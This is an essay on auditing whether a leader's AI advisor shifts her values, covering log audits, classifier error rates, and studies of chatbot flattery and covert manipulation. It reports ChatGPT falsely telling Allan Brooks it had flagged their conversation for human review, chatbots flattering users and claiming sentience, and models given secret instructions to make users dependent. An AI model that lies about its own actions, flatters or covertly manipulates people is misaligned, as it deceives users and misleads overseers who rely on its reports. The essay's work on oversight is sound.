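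Part of that gap is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked these stretches for their harmful replies. But they also suspect that the original chatbots had instructions or memories of other conversations, or used a slightly different version of the model, none of which the transcripts recorded. An auditor with only the text of Lund's chats could rerun her questions, get balanced answers and wrongly clear the advisor.

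The log also has to come from the software that runs the advisor, because a chatbot's account of its own actions may be false. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, came to believe during weeks of talking to ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he realized the chatbot had been encouraging a delusion, it repeatedly told him it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it had no way to do this. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing when he read the transcripts that he asked the company whether it was true. If Lund's advisor tells her it has read three reports on detention, the log should independently show which files it opened.

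A leader's edits to the advisor's drafts are easy to overlook because they happen outside the chat. For example, the advisor's drafts might keep calling detention without charge "a necessary protection". If Lund deletes the phrase in her first year but leaves it in during her second, the drafts alone won't show that change.

### Auditing the log

If Lund has 20 exchanges a day with the advisor on 200 days a year, the log will hold 8,000 exchanges after two years. An AI model from an unrelated company could classify all of them while people check a sample. For each exchange, the coder would record which of her goals were in conflict, which one the answer favoured, whether it relied on evidence, argument or praise, and what Lund did next. The coders should not know which of her baseline scores have changed, because their expectations may bias their coding.

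A single alarm from such a classifier deserves little trust. Suppose 1 percent of 8,000 answers are manipulative, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 72 manipulative answers and 396 others, so about 85 percent of its alarms will be false. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) reports this problem in tests of real detectors. The researchers set up small models to display ten kinds of covert influence, such as inventing a consensus, whenever a chosen topic came up. The influence was blatant and fitted into a single answer, which should have made it easy to catch, but detection became unreliable once the researchers assumed that manipulative answers were as rare as they are likely to be in practice.

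An auditor looking for drift can rely on totals instead. Suppose liberty and order conflict in 400 of Lund's exchanges, and the advisor leans towards order in 230 of them and liberty in 170. If each answer were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. The classifier's mistakes matter less here, as long as it errs equally in both directions. But answers within one conversation tend to be similar. If the 400 exchanges came from only 50 conversations, and each conversation leaned consistently one way, the same split could easily occur by chance. The auditor should also check for the lean across several topics, such as policing, protest and the press, since a lean on one bill may only reflect that bill's merits.

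Even a reliable lean towards order doesn't prove a slant, because nobody knows how often a fair advisor would favour order on these particular questions. The auditor therefore needs other answers to the same questions. The results might look like this:

| Who answers the 400 questions | Answers leaning towards order |
|---|---|
| The advisor, as logged | 230 |
| The same model, with everything in the log restored | 228 |
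| The same model, without Lund's identity and memory | 205 |
| The same model, also without the operator's instructions | 203 |
| Unrelated models, on average | 180 |

The second row checks that the rerun works. If it had shown 150, something would be missing from the log and the rows below it would mean little. Removing Lund's identity and memory reduces the number of order-leaning answers by 23, which suggests that the advisor was adjusting to her. The operator's instructions have little effect. The remaining gap of 23 between this model and the others suggests that this model is slanted, though the others could be the slanted ones.

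Moore and colleagues' method in *DelusionEval* suits these reruns. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then returned to the original text for the next message. Every model therefore answers the same questions, but the method can't show where a conversation would have gone if Lund had received different answers from the start. Each model also sees earlier replies written by another model, and may continue in a direction it would never have taken by itself.

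The length of the history matters too. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent. Deleting Lund's history therefore changes both who the user seems to be and how long the conversation has run. A better test would keep the length but replace Lund with a fictional president who has the opposite record on civil liberties. The replacement must be thorough, because clumsy name changes can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

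The auditor should use Lund's own prompts, since Srivastav and colleagues point out that steering may appear only with certain wording or certain kinds of user. But her prompts may have drifted. In her first month she might ask whether the police should be able to hold people without charge, and in her second year how long they should be able to hold them. Every model will answer the later question on the premise that the police should have this power. The auditor should therefore compare the models' answers to the early prompts separately from their answers to the late ones, and read the prompts in date order for changes in what Lund takes for granted.

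The last step is to compare the log with Lund's baseline scores. If the advisor caused the drift, its answers should have started favouring one side before her scores moved, and her scores should have moved more where she had more exposure to those answers. Suppose the advisor gave 60 more answers for order than for liberty on detention, 30 more for liberty than for order on press law, and equal numbers for each on protest. If Lund's scores moved towards order on detention, towards liberty on press law and not at all on protest, a bombing or her age would be unlikely to explain that pattern.

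However, a flattering advisor could produce the same pattern by following her, so the order of events matters as much as the amounts. With only twelve trade-offs in the baseline, the correlation between exposure and change would have to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold, and errors in her scores would make a real link look weaker.

### 1.5 million conversations, one at a time

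Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations is the largest published attempt at the first step, classification. They looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments to the AI. In action distortion, the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values. The researchers rated each conversation's *potential* for these harms because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did next.

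The data covered one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used a tool called Clio, which let them study patterns without reading individual conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from none to severe on each kind of distortion and wrote a short description of the behaviour. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group.

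Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. Rates varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on society and culture, and under 1 percent of those on software.

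These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. Over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

The researchers also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The rate rose sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10 percent. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because rates also went up within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was gradual and different people may have been leaving ratings by the end, so it doesn't establish that Claude became more distorting.

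The study's main weakness for detecting drift is that it examined each conversation in isolation. If Lund has four conversations a day on 200 days a year, then at the average rate she would have a severe reality-distorting conversation about once every 20 months. Each of the other conversations could contain a mild, defensible nudge towards order, and a classifier that read them one at a time would flag none of them. An audit of Lund has to link her conversations across months, which the privacy rules of the Claude study prevented.

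The classifier also looked for people who openly hand over their moral judgment, saying things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". A president who argues with her advisor every day and gradually comes to agree with it would score low. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent, but no signs of actual value judgment distortion. They warn against treating this as evidence that it never happens. Someone whose values have changed and who approves of the change has no regret to express, so the search would miss them.

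### Long histories of individual users

A person's full chat history can reveal how often a chatbot agreed with and flattered them, as the case of Allan Brooks shows. Brooks was 47 and had no record of mental illness. Over about three weeks in May 2025, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than a million words, and he became convinced that his new mathematics could bring down the internet. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Adler ran a sample of 200 messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. Futurism reported that more than 85 percent of the chatbot's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was special.

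Adler told Nolan that OpenAI already had tools that could detect this, but had not connected them to its other safety measures. So detection was technically possible, at least for flattery this heavy. Lund's auditor could run the same classifiers, but would need figures from other users for comparison. If the advisor agrees with Lund in 60 percent of its messages, that could be normal for the model or unusually high. Brooks escaped the delusion with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which is some support for putting a leader's questions to unrelated models. But another system could check Brooks's claim because it was about mathematics, and the weight Lund puts on liberty can't be checked that way.

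In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. A language model then read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For most codes, the team counted a score of 7 or more as a match.

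The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. On a test set of 560 judgments, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. It was less accurate on some rare categories. Of the 133 messages it flagged as expressing violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed only 82, so an auditor should have people check every rare and serious finding.

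These logs can't show how dangerous the chatbots' behaviour was, because the team recruited people who had been harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Thousands of other users may have received the same praise and ignored it. The study also found that conversations ran more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. For Lund, the nearest equivalent would be praise. If praise makes her sessions longer, the amount of praise and the time she spends with the advisor will rise together, and an auditor will struggle to tell which of them mattered.

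### What was said and what it changed

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used much the same logs to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes delusion in later messages more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. Users and chatbots can influence each other's later messages as well as their own. Including the chatbot's influence on the user improved the model's fit by far more than chance would explain, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user would write next, even after allowing for what the user had already written.

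Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on it, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. If Lund's advisor behaves the same way, one angry message from her after an attack could set a tone that the advisor keeps long after she has calmed down. An auditor could check for this by counting how many turns the advisor takes to return to its usual balance.

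Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one event can come before another without causing it. If the police foil a bombing on Monday, the advisor brings it up on Tuesday, and Lund takes a harder line on Wednesday, the log shows the advisor's message before her change, but the plot itself may have changed her view. The effects Mehta and colleagues measured also faded within a few messages, whereas value drift takes months. To study drift the same way, an auditor would need far more measurements than a handful of follow-up tests. Lund's prompts could supply them if a coder scored each one for how it treats liberty and order, but she may sometimes take a hard line only to see how the advisor responds.

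*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) shows that a transcript reveals little about the conversation's effect on the user. In the experiment, 1,035 people discussed an everyday problem, such as money or health, with GPT-4o and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to serve a harmful aim, such as making them more dependent on it. Their beliefs moved about 10 points in the intended direction, while chatbots without a secret aim moved beliefs by an average of 1.4 points.

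The researchers then gave four language models the transcripts and people's first ratings, and asked them to predict the second ratings. The best model's predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes. That is well above chance, but its typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Giving the models each person's age, background and personality scores didn't consistently help. Shen and colleagues also tried existing methods for detecting manipulation in text, and none of them correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed.

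These were short conversations about beliefs, and a reader with two years of Lund's log might do better. But the result is a reason not to infer drift from the log alone, since some users will read heavy-handed arguments without changing their views, while others may change their minds after a mild remark.

### What never reaches the log

An advisor can influence a leader by leaving things out. If it never mentions that hiring more investigators might make long detention unnecessary, no sentence in the log is false or one-sided, and a classifier that checks individual sentences will find nothing wrong. Srivastav and colleagues' ten kinds of influence include a related tactic that at least leaves some text to examine: answers so vague and hedged that users fill in the conclusion themselves.

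To look for omissions, an auditor needs a list of what the advisor could have said, written by people who have not read its answers. A defence lawyer, a police chief and a retired judge might each write down every way they know of dealing with terrorism suspects. The auditor then counts how often each option appears in the log. If all three list extra investigators but the advisor mentions them in only 2 of 60 answers on detention, the auditor should find out why. The reason may be innocent, such as a hiring freeze that Lund described in an earlier conversation.

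Asking other models the same questions takes less work, but it will miss any option that all of them tend to leave out. The order and length of the advisor's arguments are easier to measure than omissions, and they can reveal a slant that a check for omissions would miss, such as when an advisor always includes the case for liberty but puts it last and gives it one sentence.

Some conversations are missing from the logs. Lund may talk to the advisor aloud in her car, or use a personal account on her phone late at night, when she is tired and perhaps most open to influence. These gaps are unlikely to be random, because people tend to keep their most sensitive questions off an official system. An auditor can look for signs of missing conversations, such as a prompt that refers to an answer the log doesn't contain, or a week of crisis with hardly any entries.

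The AI's advice also reaches Lund through other people. If her chief of staff, her speechwriter and the officials at the justice ministry all use the same system, its emphasis will appear in briefings under their names. Her personal log might show only a few minutes of use a day, and an analysis of exposure would treat her as a light user. The auditor would need to know which briefings the staff had drafted with AI and see at least some of the logs behind them. Otherwise, comparing the subjects on which Lund consults the advisor with those on which she doesn't will understate its influence, because its advice reaches her on both.

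The log also doesn't contain President Lund's thinking. She might read an answer, close the laptop and spend an hour's walk thinking of objections to it. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, attitudes shifted even among people who never accepted any of the AI's suggestions. If Lund likewise rejected everything her advisor wrote, the log would show only the rejections, even if her attitudes had shifted.

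## Who keeps the logs and who may read them

An auditor can examine President Lund's conversations only if someone has kept the log and lets the auditor read it while Lund is still in office. In the United States, the White House, Congress and the courts have been fighting over such records since April 2026. American law probably requires the White House to keep a president's official chatbot conversations, but it gives no outsider a right to read them until the president has left office.

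### The American dispute

Until the 1970s, American presidents owned their papers and could destroy them. When Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he made an agreement that would have allowed him to order the White House tapes destroyed. Congress overrode the agreement and in 1978 passed the Presidential Records Act, which makes the records of later presidents public property. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains that the Act covers what presidents and their staff create as part of their official duties, but not purely private material. Presidents must also document their deliberations and decisions, and may destroy records only in narrow circumstances.

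The Act is decades older than ChatGPT, but its broad definition of records includes documentary material that the president or close staff "created or received" in the course of official activities. A prompt about a detention bill looks like something the president created, and the answer like something she received. The White House, which sorts the material, would find it harder to classify a late-night question about whether the job is making her callous.

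On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding, declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), argues that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and that none of them covers a president's papers. In the Office's view, Congress may seek information that helps it write laws, but keeping records for posterity is a different purpose. The Office says that, by the same logic, Congress could not seize the papers of Supreme Court justices. It also rejects the premise that a president might be a threat to the presidency, and says Congress may not "superintend the Presidency" on the theory that it cares more about the office than the president does.

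The Congressional Research Service sets out some counterarguments. The Supreme Court upheld the law on Nixon's records in 1977 and said Congress could act to preserve such material. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for United States property, a power the opinion doesn't address. The Justice Department answers that the 1977 case concerned one president's records in a crisis, and that the Court's reasoning was partly wrong.

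Historians and watchdog groups sued, and on 20 May Judge John Bates held that the Presidential Records Act is likely constitutional and directed White House staff to comply with it. Staff must preserve even documents on personal devices, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). DRG News (2026) reports that they may not create presidential records by text or disappearing message without copying an official account. The order covers White House offices and the chief of staff but does not apply to Donald Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. It therefore requires an aide who asks a chatbot about a bill to keep the exchange, but does not require this of a president who asks the same question on his own phone, although the Act still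 applies to him if it is valid.

At a hearing on 16 October, three appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his own work documents ends, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. In NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked in George W. Bush's administration, says he thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law. He objects mainly to the parts of the Act that give Congress access and presume eventual publication. He also thinks the administration wants the Supreme Court to settle the matter. Bates's order remains in force unless a higher court lifts it.

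Twelve days after the hearing, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to Trump about his reported conversation with Grok. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) claim in the letter that any prompts Trump, his staff or his advisors submitted to chatbots in their official duties, and the answers they received, belong to the United States and must be preserved by law. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) adds that Raskin and Garcia also asked about the White House's agreements with chatbot companies and whether those companies can train models on what officials type. They wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

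In the initial White House response, an official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times. This offers limited reassurance because a White House spokeswoman had told NPR earlier that month that the Act is unconstitutional. An official who believed that could say the same thing while thinking that, apart from Bates's order, the law required very little.

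The letter's claim also covers less than an auditor needs. The developer's hidden instructions and the exact version of the model may fall outside the Act, because they come from the company and a president normally never receives them. Even if the White House kept every prompt and answer, an auditor might be unable to reproduce the advisor's behaviour, which was the problem Moore and colleagues had with their transcripts. A contract could require the company to hand over its instructions and version history, so the letter's question about company agreements is probably its most useful one for detecting drift.

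### Preserved but unread

Even full compliance with the Presidential Records Act would not reveal drift in time for anyone to act on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a sitting president has exclusive control over access to the records and that the Act gives Congress no right to see them. The National Archives takes charge of the records when the president leaves office. The public must then wait five years, and the president can close some categories, including confidential communications with advisers, for up to twelve. Congress had human advisers in mind, so it is unclear whether that category covers a chatbot's answers. Even after these periods end, a current or former president can still claim privilege over particular records.

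Suppose Lund served two four-year terms under these rules and her advisor began to favour order in the first month. The public could not read their conversations from that month for about 13 years, or 20 if she closed them for the full period. A historian might then show how the advisor had changed Lund's view of detention, long after the police had begun using the power.

Her successor could find out much sooner. A new president can obtain a predecessor's records when official business requires them. John Bellinger, a legal adviser in George W. Bush's White House, told NPR that he and his colleagues sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers. A successor who planned to use the same advisor could have Lund's log audited first.

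Because Lund controls access to the log, she could also open it to an audit herself. The Justice Department's argument is about what Congress may impose on a president, so even someone who accepts it could support an audit that a president chose. As with the baseline comparisons, Lund should commit to the audit before she starts using the advisor.

An auditor needs early access to the log, including its old entries. In the earlier example, the advisor favoured order in 230 of 400 exchanges over two years, or about 29 of the 50 exchanges in each quarter. That is too few to pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, which takes at least 33 of 50. If the auditor pools the quarters, the same lean passes the threshold after about 170 exchanges, or ten months. It would take longer if answers within a conversation resemble each other, as they probably do.

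### A British disclosure

British law has let the public see some of a serving minister's chatbot queries. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT queries it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

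An auditor could learn almost nothing about Kyle's values from these queries, and might not have learned much more from a larger release. The department searches its own files and decides which conversations were official. The law has exemptions for policy still in development and for disclosures that would inhibit frank advice, so a prime minister's long argument with a chatbot about detention is much less likely to be released than a question about podcasts. An auditor also needs a continuous record, and a request produces only a snapshot. A request fails altogether if the office says that no official conversations exist, as Karsten Wildberger's ministry did in Germany.

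Publication could also make the log less complete. A minister who expects strangers to read his prompts has a reason to enter the revealing ones through a private account. British law also covers official information held in private accounts, but someone has to know about the account and search it.

### Choosing an auditor

A useful auditor would see the whole log within months, keep it secret and stay in place after reporting an unwelcome finding. No obvious candidate meets all of these requirements. The table is a judgment about how each candidate would perform in a democracy, because no country is known to have given any of them the job.

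| Auditor | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Leader's power to dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector inside the leader's office | Nearly complete, if staff cooperate | Limited | Good | Often strong |
| Legislative committee | What the leader hands over or a court enforces | Free of the leader but not of party | Poor | None |
| Court | What a lawsuit puts in dispute | High | Good, if judges read in private | None, though the leader may appoint judges |
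| AI company | Nearly complete on its own servers, including instructions | Poor, since it would audit its own product | Uncertain | Can cancel the contract |

An inspector would be the most practical choice if the job were secure. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Archivists' jobs are not secure either, since Trump dismissed the head of the National Archives in February 2025.

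A committee doesn't have that problem, but its interest depends on who leads it. Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that when George W. Bush changed how his administration applied the records law, members of both parties objected and Congress held several hearings. It contrasts this with Congress's response in 2026 to a much larger claim. Raskin and Garcia wrote as members of the minority, who cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, noted that they would be in line to lead their committees if Democrats won the House. Even a chair who issues a subpoena may end up in court, as House investigators did in 2021 when Trump sued to keep them from getting records of his first term.

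Courts are slow, and they need a legal question to answer. The plaintiffs in the records case sued in early April, won an order to preserve records in late May and were still defending that order in October. By then, nobody had read any of the conversations. Edney doubts that the plaintiffs have standing (the right to sue), which requires a concrete injury. A citizen who only suspects that a president's values have drifted would have a weaker claim. A judge would be more useful for approving the auditor's appointment and for ordering the leader's office to produce missing logs.

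The company knows things that nobody else does, such as when it changed the advisor's instructions, but it has an obvious interest in finding no problem. The House Judiciary Democrats recall that Elon Musk had Grok altered in 2025 to make it less "politically correct", after which it praised Hitler. An owner who chooses a slant is unlikely to report it as a fault. The company should therefore give the auditor evidence and leave the conclusions to someone else.

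For Lund, the best arrangement is probably an auditor whom she nominates, the legislature confirms, and only a court can remove. The auditor's term should not end when hers does. American courts might not accept this, because an executive branch official whom the president cannot dismiss raises much the same objection that the Justice Department makes to the Records Act.

### The case against close monitoring

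The Trump administration argues that keeping so many records could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president. When the Supreme Court made Nixon surrender tapes for a criminal trial, it assumed that such demands were too rare to make advisers hold back. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that requests from Congress are different because they are frequent, broad and often hostile, so frank advice is more likely to be quoted out of context.

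Lund, unlike a chatbot, has a career to protect. If she expects someone to read her prompts, she may stop asking for the best case against her own policy, because an opponent could present the question as her opinion. She would then lose one of the safer ways to use an advisor and might keep the riskier habit of having it draft her speeches. She might also move her doubts to a private phone, where no audit would find them. This objection matters for detecting drift because a log of guarded prompts is poor evidence. The Court's assumption about Nixon's advisers suggests a partial remedy. A few audits a year, by one person bound to secrecy, should inhibit her less than an open-ended threat of publication.

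Executive privilege, a president's right to keep some internal communications from Congress and the courts, is a further obstacle. In the 1977 case, the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that Nixon's records stayed within the executive branch and that career archivists did the first screening. An auditor inside the executive branch would therefore intrude on the privilege less than a congressional committee would, but a president could dismiss that auditor more easily than one outside the branch.

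If the log leaked, a foreign intelligence service could learn which arguments persuade Lund and when she is tired, and a domestic rival could damage her with one embarrassing midnight prompt. The letter to Trump suggests that rivals would also exaggerate an audit's findings. If an audit found that Lund's advisor was slightly biased on detention, her opponents would say that a machine was running the country. The letter goes from one reported conversation with Grok to the possibility that faulty chatbot advice led to the deaths of schoolchildren in Iran, although the Korea Times points out that nothing in the reporting on that strike establishes a role for Grok.

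### Sealed logs and summary reports

Lund's office could reduce these risks by encrypting the log and splitting the key between the auditor and a judge, so that neither could open it alone. For each audit, they would unlock a copy on a computer with no network connection. The auditor would run the classifier and check a sample of its results there.

Only a page of figures would leave the room. It might give the share of answers that favoured each side of the main trade-offs, the same shares for other models asked the same questions, how often the advisor praised Lund, and the number of working days with no entries. Everyone would agree on which figures to include before the first audit, which would stop the auditor from searching for embarrassing material. Sharma and colleagues similarly reported overall patterns in Claude conversations instead of individual chats.

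Even a page of figures can reveal secrets. If the number of exchanges about a neighbouring country's air defences tripled in March, a spy would correctly guess the reason. The report should therefore use broad subjects, give shares instead of counts and appear some months late. The delay does little harm if the drift is slow, but it would be a serious weakness if someone had tampered with the advisor the week before a war, so evidence of tampering should go straight to the judge and to Lund's security staff.

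The recipients of the report would have to trust figures they cannot check. The judge could test the auditor by adding to the copy some invented conversations with a known lean and seeing whether the figures changed as they should. This would expose a careless auditor, and might expose a dishonest one who didn't know which conversations were invented. It would not reveal that Lund had done her most important thinking on another device.

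### When the ruler controls every auditor

These safeguards fail if a ruler appoints the auditor, the judge and the archivist and can imprison all of them. A report that finds no drift is then almost worthless as evidence, because a frightened auditor would write the same thing whatever the log contained. A company founder with a majority of the votes has a milder form of this power, since he can replace the directors who would order an audit.

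Such a ruler might still want the logs audited for tampering, for his own protection. He has good reason to fear that a foreign company, or his own security chief, controls what his advisor tells him. He could have two agencies examine the logs, neither knowing about the other. Their officials could safely report that someone had changed the advisor's instructions, because they would be blaming someone other than the ruler. They would be much less willing to report that years of flattery had made him crueller. His audits might catch tampering but miss drift caused by the advisor agreeing with him.

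Without access to the log, outsiders could still score the leader's unscripted remarks over the years and put the questions he probably asks to the public version of the same model. If that version tended to favour repression, they would know something about the pressure on him, but not what private instructions his own copy had or whether he had yielded. If the advisor ran on a foreign company's servers, the company might hold the full record, and its home government would be strongly tempted to read it for other purposes. Otherwise the conversations may become public only after he loses power, if nobody has destroyed them by then.

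## People close to the leader as detectors

President Lund's husband has heard her argue about police powers over dinner for twenty years. If her views change, he may notice, even though he has never read her log and even if the conversation that changed them took place on a phone no auditor knows about. He is a *confidant*, someone who knows the leader well, sees them often and can speak frankly to them. Confidants see how the leader talks and behaves outside of tests, but they usually can't tell what caused a change.

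### What other people see better

Other people know some of a person's traits better than that person does, but not all. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people would be the better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and that others would be the better judges of traits that are flattering to have, such as intelligence. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that people have so much at stake in judging themselves that strong motives distort their judgment.

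To test the predictions, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. The participants then took behavioural tests, and Vazire checked the ratings against the results. Participants were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, while their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. Participants, friends and strangers did about equally well on traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness.

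In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. Vanity was not the main reason, since some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. People close to them often gave more flattering ratings, but still rated those who deserved it higher. Similarly, a husband who has always thought Lund more principled than she is can still notice that she has become less principled.

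Other studies support this, though not always strongly. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook extract, describes an experiment in which acquaintances' ratings predicted behaviour better than people's own ratings in nearly every comparison. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, used audio recorders to follow 87 people for two days and found only modest effects. Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them. A confidant's judgement of a leader is therefore about as accurate as the leader's own, but has different errors.

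Vazire tested personality traits, so it is uncertain how far her findings apply to values. The weight Lund gives to liberty is hard for others to observe, which is a reason to trust her own judgment. But as a former civil rights lawyer, she would not want to conclude that she now cares less about rights, so other people may judge this more accurately. Vazire wrote in a reply to comments at the National Humanities Center that even friends find traits of this kind hard to detect, and that the people closest to someone are probably the best judges. Lund's husband or sister should therefore do better than her cabinet colleagues. The difference may be smaller for a president than for most people, because her colleagues watch her act on her values every week.

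Some changes may escape everyone's notice. *Believing in one's abilities*, which applies Vazire's model to abilities, reports that in some instances neither people themselves nor those who knew them had any insight. The friends in Vazire's study gave their ratings only once, and knowing which of two friends is more intelligent is a different skill from noticing that one of them has changed.

### What relatives notice in dementia

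Doctors who assess someone for dementia often also question a relative, because many patients are unaware of their own decline. In one common questionnaire, the IQCODE, a person who knows the patient well compares the patient's memory and reasoning with what they were ten years earlier. Lund's confidants would make a similar comparison of Lund's values.

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) is more directly about values. It surveyed 248 relatives and friends of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease, which is best known for damaging memory, or ALS, which mainly damages movement. Most respondents were spouses or partners who saw the patient every day. They rated how much the patient had changed on moral traits such as honesty and compassion, and on traits with little moral content such as curiosity and humour.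 They also answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed to be the same person.

Family members rated how far the patient was still the same person underneath, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor of a sense that the patient had become someone else. With the other symptoms held equal, one standard deviation more moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived change of identity, compared with 0.15 for loss of language. Memory loss and changes in traits less tied to morality had no measurable effect.

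So moral change matters a great deal to the people closest to a patient, which suggests they would pay attention to it. But the survey did not test whether they notice it early or judge it accurately. The respondents already knew the diagnosis and had first seen symptoms eight years earlier on average, and each of them rated both the moral change and the change of identity. Lund's drift would also look different from a patient's. A president who has come to prefer order to liberty may be as honest and as kind to her sister as ever, so her family might see no change in her.

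Strohminger and Nichols also found that relationships had suffered more when patients had changed morally, and that this link was explained by the sense that the patient had become a different person. If the same happens around Lund, the friend who notices the most change could be the first to stop seeing Lund.

### Families of chatbot users

Relatives and colleagues have warned about the effects of chatbots in recent years. Etienne Brisson started a support group called the Human Line Project in 2025 after a member of his family became delusional while using ChatGPT. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that people in the technology industry spoke out when a prominent investor in OpenAI appeared to have a breakdown linked to ChatGPT. The investor's wealth and status make this case more like Lund's than most.

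These cases were easier to notice because they were dramatic. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61 percent of patients with "AI psychosis", psychosis in which a chatbot plays a part, were having their first psychotic episode. A relative who sees someone lose touch with reality for the first time sees a sharp change. Drift in Lund would be harder to notice, because Lund would be healthy, busy and defending a position that half of parliament shares.

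The accounts also can't show how often families notice, because families that notice nothing don't report anything. Some families have missed even very serious cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, lived with his parents. They have said they learned what he had been telling ChatGPT only when they searched his phone after his death.

### Howe, Clementine Churchill and the toe-holder

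The idea that a leader needs someone to notice when they change predates chatbots. David Owen, a British foreign secretary in the 1970s who had trained in neurology and psychiatry, argues that power can alter a leader's personality. He and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson called the result hubris syndrome. Its signs include recklessness, excessive confidence and contempt for advice. In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) notes that psychiatry's diagnostic systems do not include the syndrome and argues that they should.

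Owen believes a "toe-holder", a stable voice that holds the leader back, can protect a leader (*Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, The Conversation). He credits the word to Louis Howe, Franklin Roosevelt's adviser. He names his wife and his assistant of thirty years as his own toe-holders, both prepared to tell him when he is behaving badly.

According to the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project's *Louis McHenry Howe (1871-1936)*, Howe took over Franklin Roosevelt's state senate campaign in 1912, moved into the White House with him two decades later and continued to speak bluntly to him. Howe entered hospital in August 1935 and died the following April.

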